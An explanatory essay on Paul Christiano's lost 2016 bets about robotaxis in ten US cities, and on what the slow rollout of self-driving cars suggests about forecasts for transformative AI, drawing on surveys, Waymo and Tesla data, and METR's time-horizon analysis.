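# Paul Christiano's "Self-driving car bets" and what slow robotaxis imply for AI timelines

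## The bets and the forecasts around them, 2016 to 2019

Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Only Phoenix clearly qualified by then, so he lost; the tenth city didn't qualify until 2026. People who forecast AI still discuss the bets, partly because self-driving cars seemed close years before most people could ride in one, and partly because Christiano's forecasts about AI in general are influential.

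He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and has advised the US government on testing advanced models. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board. That November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). People who hear a forecast like that look up the forecaster's record, and his includes the car bets, a miss that he wrote up himself.

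### What he bet on

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers within a mapped service area, with no human driver aboard. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) sets out a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road and does everything else, so this counts as driver assistance. At level 3, the car does all the driving but may ask the human to take over. A level 4 car never needs a human to take over, but it can drive itself only in some places or conditions. A level 5 car can drive itself anywhere, and in any conditions, that a human driver could manage.

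SAE (2021) gives a "local driverless taxi" as an example of level 4. TechSpot's *Waymo's autonomous cars are now picking up Phoenix riders* includes a simpler test from John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project. By his test, a level 4 car can take someone who is blind or has no driving licence from one point to another.

Christiano's bets required only level 4 autonomy. Cars that operated within a limited area in each of ten cities would satisfy them, even if those cars could not drive across the country or in a snowstorm. Many public forecasts of the time were about level 5 or did not specify a level, which makes them hard to compare with his.

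Christiano made the first bet in early 2016 and repeated it, with variations, about a dozen times, because almost everyone he met disagreed with him. Some of the bets added a stricter condition, that the service cover more than half of commutes within each city, counting days lost to weather and trips that start or end outside the service area. His stated probabilities did not apply to that version. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours looking into the field. He wanted to test the general principle that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology cannot do today.

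In a bet at even odds, both sides stake the same amount, so with a stake of 1 and a probability *p* of winning, the expected gain is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is zero at 50%. In April 2016 Christiano put the probability of ten cities at 60%, which gave each bet an expected gain of 0.2 of the stake. By mid 2017 his estimate was 50 to 60%, and by 2018 it was under 50%, which favored the other side of the bet. In 2023 he decided that the right estimate in 2016 would have been 30 to 40%. At 30%, each bet had an expected loss of 0.4 of the stake. Making a dozen bets did not spread the risk, because nearly all of them depended on the same event.

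Christiano could have asked for better odds. Someone who thought the chance was 10% should have been willing to bet up to nine dollars against his one. He offered even odds because he wanted to stake out a position and make as many bets as possible, not to profit. An even-odds bet shows only which side of 50% a person is on, so the dozen bets he lost don't distinguish sceptics who thought ten cities slightly unlikely from those who thought the idea absurd.

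Optimists at the time could cite Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning*, which reported that the company's test drivers in California took back control for safety reasons 0.8 times per thousand miles in 2015. In 2016 the rate was 0.2, or about once every 5,000 miles. If it had kept falling fourfold each year, the interval would have reached about 1.3 million miles by 2020, and anyone extrapolating this way would have thought seven years was ample. But that extrapolation assumes that the rare failures at the end can be fixed as quickly as the common ones at the start. Waymo also set its own threshold for what counted as a takeover.

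### Was there wild overoptimism?

In 2023, Christiano wrote that most experts and people in tech had thought self-driving cars were unlikely to be ready by that year. Almost everyone he had talked to thought a 50% chance was too high, and the three who worked on the cars thought it was crazy. He rejected the common story that people had been wildly overoptimistic, and attributed that impression to company valuations (which even a modest chance of success can justify), headlines too vague to count as forecasts, and Elon Musk.

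Three insiders are a small sample, though their views are some evidence of what the industry thought. If half of the industry had thought ten cities more likely than not, three people chosen at random would all have been sceptics one time in eight. But these were people Christiano happened to talk to, and it is unknown how they differed from their colleagues.

A survey from the year before the bets is evidence against Christiano's claim about "people in tech". In March 2015 a council of the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts in information technology when they expected 21 technological changes to arrive, and received 816 responses. About 78% expected driverless cars to make up 10% of all cars on US roads by 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015). The average expected date was 2026, excluding respondents who answered "never". Reaching 10% of US cars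 is much harder than running taxis in ten cities, so someone who expected it by 2025 would be unlikely to doubt that the technology would be ready in 2023. I think Christiano's claim is wrong if he meant "people in tech" broadly.

The survey is much weaker evidence of what people who understood driving expected, because its respondents had high hopes for technology in general. Of them, 82% expected an implantable mobile phone to be on sale by 2025, and 76% expected surgeons to have transplanted a 3D-printed liver by then. Each respondent picked a range of dates, so the 78% is a share of respondents and not a probability.

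Analysts closer to the car industry were more careful. McKinsey, whose forecast appears in the World Economic Forum's *How long until we're driving electric cars?* (2016), thought that fully autonomous vehicles were unlikely to go on sale before 2020 and might reach 15% of new cars in 2030. Since people keep their cars for years, that forecast is incompatible with such vehicles making up a tenth of all cars in 2025. The US road-safety regulator was even more cautious. In December 2018, its page *Automated Vehicles for Safety* forecast only partial automation, such as lane keeping and traffic-jam assistance, between 2016 and 2025, with full automation coming later. The regulator's forecast has proved more accurate than the survey. By April 2025, the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) acknowledged that large-scale rollout would be "slower than once anticipated".

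Musk's forecasts are the best known of those made by named individuals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks repeated a list of them, compiled by the journalist Victor Luckerson, in his May 2019 essay *AGI Has Been Delayed*, which also drew a lesson for AI in general. In 2015 Musk predicted "complete autonomy" for Teslas by 2017, with regulatory approval a year later. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 that people would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. In April 2019 he promised a million cars the following year that would need no human attention. Brooks correctly predicted that no Tesla taxis would be working without a safety driver at the end of 2020.

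Chris Urmson's forecasts are more interesting, because he had led Google's car project and knew the engineering. He once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. By 2019, when he was running the self-driving company Aurora, he was talking about "the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took this as an insider's admission that the problem was hard. A reader replied in the comments with fuller quotations, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and the 30 to 50 years covered the slow spread afterwards. In 2018 Urmson had also said that Aurora's partners wanted tens of thousands of vehicles in 2020 or 2021. Brooks correctly answered that none of this amounted to level 5, but Christiano's bets did not require level 5, and tens of thousands of robotaxis in 2021 would probably have won them for him.

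Waymo was making similar plans. By December 2018 it had agreed to buy up to 62,000 minivans and 20,000 electric Jaguars, according to Axios' *With baby steps, Waymo launches first self-driving taxi service* (2018). Nearly two years later its driverless service in Phoenix had just over 300 vehicles. As with Christiano's point about valuations, a company may reserve cars it has only a modest chance of needing. Target dates are also a poor guide to what a company's engineers believe, because companies use them to attract money and staff. Industry leaders such as Musk and Urmson were publicly optimistic, but finding out whether their engineers agreed would take a poll asking them for the probability of a level 4 service in a given number of cities by a given date.

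### A crowd's 15%, and a doubtful "yes"

Volunteers on a public forecasting site, who were not experts on cars, did put probabilities on a dated question about robotaxis. From July 2017 to August 2018, the Wharton School and the forecasting company Good Judgment ran a tournament on electric and self-driving vehicles that drew nearly 1,600 forecasters. In November 2017, Waymo (2017) announced that some of its cars were driving around the Phoenix area with nobody in the driver's seat. The organisers then asked them whether Waymo would launch "a driverless transportation service open to the public" before 1 July 2018.

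Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde (2018) report in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* that the crowd's forecast started at about 75%, fell to about 40% in early December, recovered to 50% by the end of the year, and then dropped through January to 15%, where it stayed. Hardly any individual forecaster believed 15%. Almost all were more than 80% sure of one answer or the other, and most of them had chosen "no", citing legal liability, public mistrust and general uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues give the number of forecasters as 370 in one place and 520 in another, but 520 is probably a copying error, because it is also their count for a question about a Tesla factory in China.

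On 13 March 2018 the organisers resolved the question as "yes". They relied on press reports, including Korosec's (2018) *Waymo Early Riders Can Hail Actual Driverless Minivans Now*, that members of Waymo's early rider programme could hail a minivan with no test driver at the wheel. Under the question's rules, the early rider programme counted as public, and a safety operator could be in the car but not in the driver's seat.

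Later reporting makes the "yes" look generous. In November 2018, Waymo reportedly put safety drivers back behind the wheel of its most advanced prototypes, after a year in which they had generally sat in the passenger seat or the back (Highways Magazine, *Waymo “plays it safe” using safety drivers in testing*, 2018). When the company launched its commercial service that December, an employee was in the driver's seat. Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) dates the first early-rider trips without a safety driver to the summer of 2019, more than a year after the organisers had closed the question. Krafcik said in the same report that it had taken two years to get three cars running fully driverless at the same time.

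These accounts may be compatible. If early riders in March 2018 travelled with a Waymo employee in another seat, the answer was "yes" under the rules, and Bloomberg's date is also right. But most people would not call that a driverless service open to the public. Waymo opened one on 8 October 2020, when it let ordinary customers in Phoenix hail cars with nobody in the front seats (Waymo 2020). Until then, its driverless riders had been a select group under non-disclosure agreements, and in early 2020 they took only 5 to 10% of its weekly trips, which totalled a little over a thousand.

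Whether the crowd was too optimistic or too sceptical about Waymo depends on which answer is used. Scored by squared error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, a forecast of 15% gets 0.72 if the answer was "yes" and 0.02 if it was "no". Under the official resolution, the crowd was far too sceptical. On the ordinary meaning of the words, it was right to abandon its early optimism. The other questions fit that second reading better. The crowd began on the optimistic side in six of the eight about self-driving vehicles, and in five of those six it grew more pessimistic over time. For instance, it gave General Motors a 70% chance of testing a self-driving car in New York City by April 2018, then cut that to about 35% in the first half of January, and the test did not happen.

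## The 2023 retrospective and its comparison with transformative AI

Christiano published his account of the bets on 29 July 2023, the month they fell due. Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified, and it had done so only since 2022. Readers brought up Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which was carrying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin and was announcing more cities. Others replied that Cruise had a waiting list in San Francisco, and that many of the riders it admitted could use the cars only between 10 pm and 5 am, in half the city. A generous count might reach three cities. In another discussion that year, Christiano recalled that his median forecast in 2017 had been 10 to 20 cities, which was far too high.

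In revising his 2016 estimate to 30 to 40%, he gave more weight to how many cities ten is and to the consensus of experts, which can reflect real barriers that they find hard to put into words. At 30% he would still have been more optimistic than most people he met. He would have made fewer bets, at better odds, and lost many of them.

Christiano also wrote that a probability of 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. By 2023 the technology and regulations were mature enough for robotaxis to operate, so when they reached the tenth city depended on things nobody could have forecast precisely in 2016, such as the pandemic's effect on ride-hailing.

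A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 saw about a two-thirds chance that the wait would be between half and double their median estimate. If the wait is lognormally distributed with a median of *m* years, the probability of ten cities within seven years is Φ(ln(7/*m*)/ln 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each probability therefore implies a median wait.

| Probability of ten cities within seven years | Probability of "no" | Implied median wait |
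|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | about 6 years |
| 30% | 70% | about 10 years |
| 10% | 90% | about 17 years |

The tenth city qualified about ten years after the first bet. On these assumptions, the 60% forecast was too early by a factor of 1.7, and the 10% forecast was too late by the same factor. The two errors are equal only because of the assumed spread, and a narrower one would favour the sceptic. One outcome can't show that ten years was the right median in 2016. But a forecaster who said 10% must either have expected a much longer wait than the actual one or have been very sure of the date.

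### Is driving an easy problem?

Christiano argued that nobody knows whether driving or engineering is harder for AI. Humans evolved to be excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so driving could easily be as hard for a machine as engineering or science, or harder. Slow progress on self-driving cars would imply that automated engineers are a long way off if AI should master driving years before it can do an engineer's job, as people often assume.

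This is an application of Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers play draughts well than to make them see and move like a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it rather badly. Seeing feels easy because the brain does the work without our noticing. Christiano pointed out that the idea that perception is the easy part had gone out of fashion well before 2016, so he had not made this up to excuse a lost bet.

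The paradox removes the reason for assuming that driving must come first, so the delay in robotaxis is weak evidence about when AI will write software. We can't infer how hard driving is from the paradox alone. Roads have lanes, signs and rules that make other people's behaviour more predictable, and humans did not evolve to drive at motorway speed.

Driving software is also limited by something unrelated to the task itself, which is that its computer has to fit in the car. Developers can usually improve a neural network by making it bigger, and a data centre has more room for that than a car does. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has made this argument, and it appeared in the comments on Christiano's post with some arithmetic. Tesla's driving chip uses about 36 watts, or 0.36 kilowatt-hours over ten hours, which is about two thirds of one percent of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A computer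 that drew ten times as much power would reduce the car's range by about 6%, and one that drew a hundred times as much would reduce it drastically. Another commenter replied that chips improve too, and gave figures by which Tesla's planned next computer would be roughly a hundred times as fast as the one it used several generations earlier.

Ted Sanders thought human-level AI very unlikely by 2043 and cited self-driving as part of the evidence. In a 2023 exchange, Christiano replied that cars had too little computing power for Sanders to learn much from their failures. Sanders doubted that AI could match a brain by 2043 even with 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, it would need 10<sup>16</sup>, and existing cars had about 10<sup>14</sup>. Christiano concluded that Sanders should have expected the cars to fail however good their algorithms were. Sanders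 called this an excellent argument but resisted the conclusion, because the cars still coped badly with unmapped routes, crowded car parks and heavy snow, which might need far more computation.

Research at Waymo suggests that the size limit matters less than the comment implied, at least for part of the driving task. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The models predicted where other road users would go and, after further training, planned the car's own path. Their errors and their failures in simulated driving both fell predictably as training computation increased. For the same training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, though it needed more data. Its ideal size grew as the 0.63 power of training computation,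 so a computer that can run a model ten times larger lets the developer make good use of roughly 40 times as much training computation.

These models received a description of the scene with every car and pedestrian already located, so the result does not cover perception. The gains also seemed to be levelling off, which may reflect a limit of the task or just of the data. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) says more boldly that developers can have something close to "certainty" that more data and larger models will improve performance, but Baniodeh and colleagues had too narrow a range of computing budgets to establish a scaling law for driving performance itself.

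According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains large "teacher" models that no car could run in real time, then trains smaller models to imitate them. Cars can therefore benefit from scale, but less directly than a chatbot can. This is another reason to expect driving to lag behind work that a data centre can do, but it has no bearing on how hard that other work is.

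### Rare mistakes, and the gap after "pretty good"

Christiano thought people were reading too much into one example when they concluded from self-driving that reliability would hold back AI everywhere. Driving is unusual even when people do it, because most minutes are easy and the job is largely to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Software engineers, by contrast, can think for as long as they like and test what they have written. The exceptional moments that matter in their work are more often opportunities than dangers.

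Engineers count reliability in nines, where each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. If tests catch nine out of ten of an AI system's faulty attempts at a program and the programmer discards those, the remaining code has nearly one more nine than the system's unfiltered output. Driving doesn't allow this filtering, because a car that misjudges a junction cannot go back and try again. Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of Waymo's onboard software, made the same point in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that physical AI has no refresh button. Christiano's contrast with driving is weaker for jobs whose mistakes are harmful and hard to undo, such as surgery, and for software agents that act on live systems before anyone has checked their work.

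He did draw one general lesson about reliability, which is that there is a big gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", and someone who looks only at academic benchmarks will underestimate it. He had underestimated it himself with cars, as an outsider, and had made similar mistakes about machine learning before he had worked in it for years. This gap between a system that usually works and one that people can leave unsupervised is the part of the retrospective that counts most against short AI timelines. But he still thought estimates of how long the gap takes to close should be very uncertain.

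Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, wrote in the comments that the gap arises because people see one main obstacle between a technology and its use. Once engineers overcome it, they discover a string of smaller problems that they also have to solve. Another reader asked for historical cases and got two. One was the steam engine, which inventors had patented and modified for about a century before it was widely used in boats. The other was the Manhattan Project, which turned something that worked in theory into a bomb. The project took only a few years, so engineers can solve the smaller problems quickly when they have enough people and money.

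Barak also expected AI to arrive as an increasingly capable assistant long before it could replace a worker. Cars had followed that order, with driver assistance on sale for years before robotaxis carried the public. An assistant can be useful while it still makes mistakes, because a person supervises it. But a forecaster could accept everything Barak wrote and still expect the step from assistant to replacement to take two years or twenty.

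### Why the update is small

Christiano's last lesson was to put more trust in sceptical priors, or starting assumptions that a technology will take longer than its current progress suggests. He thought this applied equally to AI in general, but that the update was small. The table shows why the update is small. Someone who had said 60% gave "no" a probability of 0.4, and someone who had said 10% gave it 0.9, so the miss favours the sceptic by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1. Against someone who had said 30%, the ratio is only about 1.3 to 1.

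Someone who in 2016 thought the 60% view and the 10% view equally likely to be right would have forecast 35%. After the miss, they should raise their weight on the sceptical view from 50% to about 69%. Their forecast on a new question of the same kind, with the same two views, would then be about 25%. That is a real change, but it doesn't justify going from expecting a technology within the decade to dismissing it.

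If the dozen bets had been about unrelated technologies, the ratio would be 2.25 to the twelfth power, or about 17,000 to 1. Since nearly all of them depended on the same event, together they provide little more evidence than one bet would.

A plain "no" leaves out how far short the count fell. A forecaster who gave "yes" a 60% chance would have been less surprised by eight cities than by one. If that forecaster had given a 15% chance to a count of one or less, and the sceptic had given it 60%, the result would favour the sceptic's view by 4 to 1. Christiano did not discuss this. He would have to answer that city counts tend to jump, because a service that works and is legal in one place can spread quickly to others. On that view, the count may go from one to ten in only a few years. He could not blame bad luck, because he wrote that his default guess was that events had taken a middling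 course.

Christiano also compared his mistaken self-driving forecast with his other forecasts about AI over the same seven years, which he said had erred about equally often in both directions. If so, a large correction for optimism would have made some of those other forecasts less accurate. He said he thought his overall record was quite good, but that readers shouldn't believe him. Without a list of the forecasts, they can't check his claim.

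### The same 30% for transformative AI

Christiano defined transformative AI as systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of arbitrary human experts. He expected such systems to end the present way of life, for good or ill, and in July 2023 he gave them roughly a 30% chance of arriving by July 2033. In retrospect, he thought about the same probability would have been right for self-driving cars in 2016. He did not derive one figure from the other, and said only that seeing things take a surprisingly long time had tempered his AI timelines, though not enough to bring his estimate below 30%.

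The threshold is about impact, so AI could meet it without matching every expert at everything. Christiano discussed this with a commenter who had spent several years on software infrastructure for self-driving cars and who told him he was "badly wrong, again". When Christiano asked whether 30% was too high or too low, the engineer said it was too low and put 90% on AI reaching self-sustaining growth by July 2033. This meant that AI would either earn more than it cost or, with robots, build most of what it needed to expand. Christiano agreed that AI would not have to equal the best experts to do this, and said he expected the first transformative systems to be weaker than experts in some respects and stronger, faster or cheaper in others.

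The same engineer had a different explanation for the slow progress of self-driving cars, which was that a robotaxi still cost more to run than it earned. If robotaxis had been profitable, the engineer argued, Waymo would have raised as many billions as it needed and expanded across the US and Europe at once. Progress also depended on the employees of two companies, Waymo and Cruise, each of which was probably improving a single closed system one version at a time. The argument about money explains well why a working service might stay in one city, and it concerns a bottleneck in deployment, a subject Christiano's lessons hardly address. Another commenter suggested public resistance as a second deployment bottleneck, since protesters had found that they could disable the cars with traffic cones. The argument about closed development is less useful for distinguishing self-driving cars from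 transformative AI, because most of the leading AI models are also built by a few companies that guard their methods.

In October 2023 Patel asked Christiano, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures much of a star's energy. Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Building a Dyson sphere is far more demanding than transformative AI, though he thought AI might be able to do it only a couple of years after it could do most human jobs. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it reaches about 29% in mid 2035, two years after the deadline in his post, so the two forecasts roughly agree. The Dyson sphere figures are not precise. He told Patel that he had worked them out six to nine months earlier, and that the reasoning he had just gone through might imply 60% by 2040.

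That reasoning includes something like Barak's smaller problems. Christiano put about 50% on the possibility that a system trained with 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute would still need a great deal of work before it could do many jobs. He also said that the rule that things take longer than people think mattered most to him for forecasts of three or four years, and less for ten or twenty. On that view, the lesson from self-driving cars should lower his 2030 figure more than his 2033 one.

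### Specialists who disagreed in opposite directions

Self-driving cars and transformative AI both looked like a 30% chance, but the argument for trusting the AI estimate more is that Christiano had spent far more time on the subject. He had spent 10 to 20 hours on self-driving and an hour or two on the forecast, compared with thousands of hours on transformative AI, including hundreds on forecasting it. One commenter doubted that this helped, since more hours do not fix a flawed model. They can also make the person using it more confident. But part of what Christiano lacked in 2016 was an insider's sense of what could go wrong, which people tend to gain from years of work in a field.

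He put more emphasis on what specialists thought. The people he knew in self-driving had considered a 30% chance by July 2023 too high. The advanced AI researchers he most respected, and who he thought had the best records over the previous ten years, tended to consider a 30% chance by July 2033 too low. Investors, public intellectuals and the wider machine-learning community seemed to him to hold similar views in the two cases, so the main difference was in the views of the people building the technology. If the self-driving specialists were right to be doubtful, the AI researchers may also be right about their own field.

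The comparison is uneven because Christiano chose the two groups differently. The car specialists were whoever he happened to talk to. He chose AI researchers he respected, and people tend to respect those who think like them. Choosing researchers by track record would also skew the comparison, because AI had improved quickly for ten years and anyone who habitually predicted fast progress would have done well. Their record would be poor evidence of how well they could forecast a decade in which progress slowed.

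People may also join a field because they expect it to succeed soon. Someone who thought transformative AI was a century away would have had less reason to spend a career on it. Christiano's post doesn't address this, but he could have given a fairly good reply. Self-driving companies also attract people who hope the technology will work, and those people were still sceptical. Selection for optimism therefore can't explain the whole difference between the two groups unless it is much stronger in AI. It may well be, since an engineer might work on cars for the salary or the robotics, while many of the researchers working on advanced AI before 2020 had joined because they expected it to transform the world.

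To settle the matter, Christiano would need forecasts from all the researchers at several AI companies, including those he respects less, and the same from car engineers in 2016. The engineers' forecasts are probably lost. That leaves only weak evidence that 30% was not too high. One commenter thought it might even be too low, because Christiano had been too optimistic as a newcomer and, now an expert, might be correcting for a beginner's mistake he no longer made.

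## Does the delay carry over to other work? The argument from 2019 to 2025

Christiano wrote in 2023 that nobody knew whether driving or engineering was harder for AI. In 2019, Rodney Brooks had made an argument that doesn't depend on the answer. He reasoned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level capabilities, ought to be able to drive a car, since people can. Driving takes less than general intelligence, so AGI can't arrive before a machine that drives as well as a person. If such cars were 30 to 50 years away, as Chris Urmson had apparently said, AGI was at least as far off, and Brooks thought it was much further.

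Readers objected that cities could put beacons in the road, or let one system direct all the cars. Brooks agreed that cities would probably adapt their roads and that this would bring driverless cars sooner, but he called the objection irrelevant because his argument was about cars that could cope with roads as they are.

The argument is valid if AGI must be able to drive, but it also works in reverse. Someone who expected AGI by 2035 would infer that machines will be able to drive by then and that Urmson's estimate was too long. Brooks therefore needed a reason to trust the forecast about cars over the one about AGI, and his reason was that Urmson had worked on cars for more than ten years. Urmson's fuller remarks weaken this case, because his 30 to 50 years was an estimate for the spread of driverless cars, which doesn't limit how soon someone could build a more capable machine.

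Brooks also applied the bound to the AGI forecasts of 18 experts, himself included, in a book by Martin Ford. Their average date was 2099, which he called wildly optimistic. But Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years for self-driving cars, counted from 2019, gives 2049 to 2069, so the experts' average already put AGI at least 30 years later. The charge of optimism therefore depends on Brooks's further belief that driving is a very low bound, for which he gave little argument. The bound is evidence against the view of the 37% of respondents at a 2018 conference who expected human-level AI within five to ten years. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's forecast, because software that did the work of every expert with a desk job would be transformative even if it could not drive.

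A 2023 version of the argument uses probabilities. If AGI were going to arrive by 2035, one might expect full self-driving, a narrower problem, to be solved well before then. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, and thinks cars would still fall short of level 5 in 2023 in 70% of the futures where AGI arrives by 2035 and in 95% of the others. Seeing that cars do fall short should lower the forecast from 30% to about 24%. The drop would be large only if the forecaster were confident that self-driving would come many years before AGI. AI can change a lot in the twelve years from 2023 to 2035. In 2011, twelve years before this version of the argument, few researchers took neural networks seriously.

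### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, bases his warning on how that work went. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that an early Waymo car had given him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. He thought then that the product was very close, but progress was slow. He said that the gap between a demonstration and a product is large wherever failure is costly, and that engineers close it in a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes the same amount of work.

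If he is right, each equal block of work cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. The first block takes a system from zero to 90% success, the second adds nine percentage points, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.09. The success rate therefore almost stops rising after the first demonstrations, even though the engineers are as productive as before. An outsider who has seen only 90% success can't tell how many more tenfold cuts the job needs.

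Under Karpathy's rule, each nine takes the same amount of work, but a forecaster needs to know how much time it takes. A company that doubles its engineers, data and computing power may add a nine in half the time. Karpathy guessed that his team at Tesla had added two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. Another field could also need a constant amount of work per nine and still add them much faster.

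He also rejected the idea that software is a safe exception. Much casual programming can tolerate mistakes, he said, but production code cannot, because one error may expose the personal data of millions of people. Christiano, by contrast, had treated software engineering as different from driving. Both have a point, since a programmer can test code before anyone uses it, as Christiano said, but an attacker may find a flaw that the tests missed.

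Karpathy said in 2025 that self-driving was still not finished. Robotaxi fleets were small and cost more than they earned, and remote staff helped the cars when they got stuck, so he thought companies had partly moved the person out of sight. He said he did not know the details of Waymo's system. People who doubt that AGI is near have made the same observations and asked why Waymo, which had reserved tens of thousands of vehicles in 2018, had only about 2,000 in service in August 2025. The fleet may be small because the software needs too much help, or because the cars and their sensors are expensive. If the reason is expensive hardware, the size of the fleet is a poor guide to how fast software will take over desk work.

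The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on such delays outside the laboratory. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expected AI to change the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. One of their examples is self-driving, which improves through real-world experience that companies can gather only as fast as safety allows. Rapid progress on benchmarks does not undermine their argument, because they expect the slow part to come afterwards, when organisations build products and learn to rely on them.

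### Why it takes so long to prove that a car is safe

Counting deaths is the most direct way to compare a driverless car with a human driver, but deaths are rare. In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated how far cars would have to drive to make this comparison, using the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the probability that it would drive *m* miles without a death would be e<sup>−λ*m*</sup>, where λ is the death rate per mile. To show with 95% confidence that the car is no more dangerous, its developer needs it to drive without a death until this probability falls to 5%, which takes *m* = ln 20/λ, or about 275 million miles.

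A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover 22 million miles a year and need about twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, even if the car were much safer than a human driver. Developers can get evidence sooner from minor crashes and injuries, which are more frequent, but they have to assume that a car with few of these also has few fatal crashes. They can also simulate billions of miles, but this helps them assess rare dangers only if the simulation includes the right ones.

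Developers also keep changing the software. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, specified operating conditions and evidence for the exact system in use. When a developer changes the model or one of its tools, the old evidence may no longer apply. If a company took twelve years to prove one version safe, it would be using a different version by the time it finished.

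The same formula implies that reliability is much easier to show for work that a computer can check. To show that a program-writing system fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 successes in a row, which many computers working in parallel might produce overnight. Those successes are evidence only about the kinds of task tested, and only if the tests detect failures.

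### METR's comparison of driving with software

Data on AI progress can partly answer whether other work is following driving's slow path. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025 by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, compares rates of improvement across different kinds of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human professional, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR had already found that horizons on software and research tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. The new study used published scores to estimate horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including mathematics contests, science questions and the use of a computer through its screen.

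The method assumes that longer tasks are harder. METR fits a curve in which the probability of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + e<sup>−β log₂(*h*/*t*)</sup>), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated both *h* and β for benchmarks whose published results broke scores down by task or difficulty. For benchmarks with only an overall score, it assumed a β of 0.6, its average on the software tasks. At that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR left some video benchmarks out of the main comparison because the length of a video hardly affected whether models answered correctly.

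Nobody publishes driving scores by task, so METR used a different method for driving. It took the distances between disengagements, the moments when a driver takes over from Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Owners report these through surveys and two tracking apps. METR converted miles to minutes at 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task. If failures come at a constant rate, the software has a 50% chance of completing a drive that lasts ln 2, or 0.69, times the mean time between failures, so METR multiplied the mean time by that number.

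Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. Horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

Each added nine of reliability is a tenfold improvement, or about 3.3 doublings. That takes about five and a half years at Tesla's 20-month doubling time, and about 13 months at a four-month doubling time. Karpathy's guess of two or three nines in five years implies a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement, whereas doubling every 20 months gives only eightfold. He was guessing, and the two figures may cover different years or count different failures, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that 20 months is the doubling time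 for self-driving in general.

A system has to be more reliable to work unsupervised, which limits it to much shorter tasks. With a constant failure rate, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>, where *h* is the system's horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. For a 99% chance, the task can be only 1/69 as long as the horizon. A system with a 100-minute horizon would reach 99% only on tasks of about a minute and a half, or about half a minute on METR's own curve, which has a β of 0.6. At a constant failure rate, extending the 99% horizon to 100 minutes would take 6.1 doublings, which is about two years if the horizon doubles every four months and about ten years at Tesla's pace. The gap between a demonstration and a product can therefore be as large as a sceptic believes and still take less than a decade to close.

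### How far to trust the comparison

Tesla is a questionable proxy for progress in self-driving. Owners may use the system only where they know it works, and they take over for reasons other than danger. METR considered it a bigger problem that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla and did not publish the necessary data. The little data Waymo has published suggests faster improvement. Its rate of safety takeovers in California fell fourfold between 2015 and 2016, so the distance between takeovers doubled about every six months. That is about as fast as the slower benchmarks in METR's main group improved. But it took almost four more years before the public could hail Waymo's cars with nobody in the front seats. This is only one year of data, but it shows that fast improvement early in a project doesn't guarantee a product soon.

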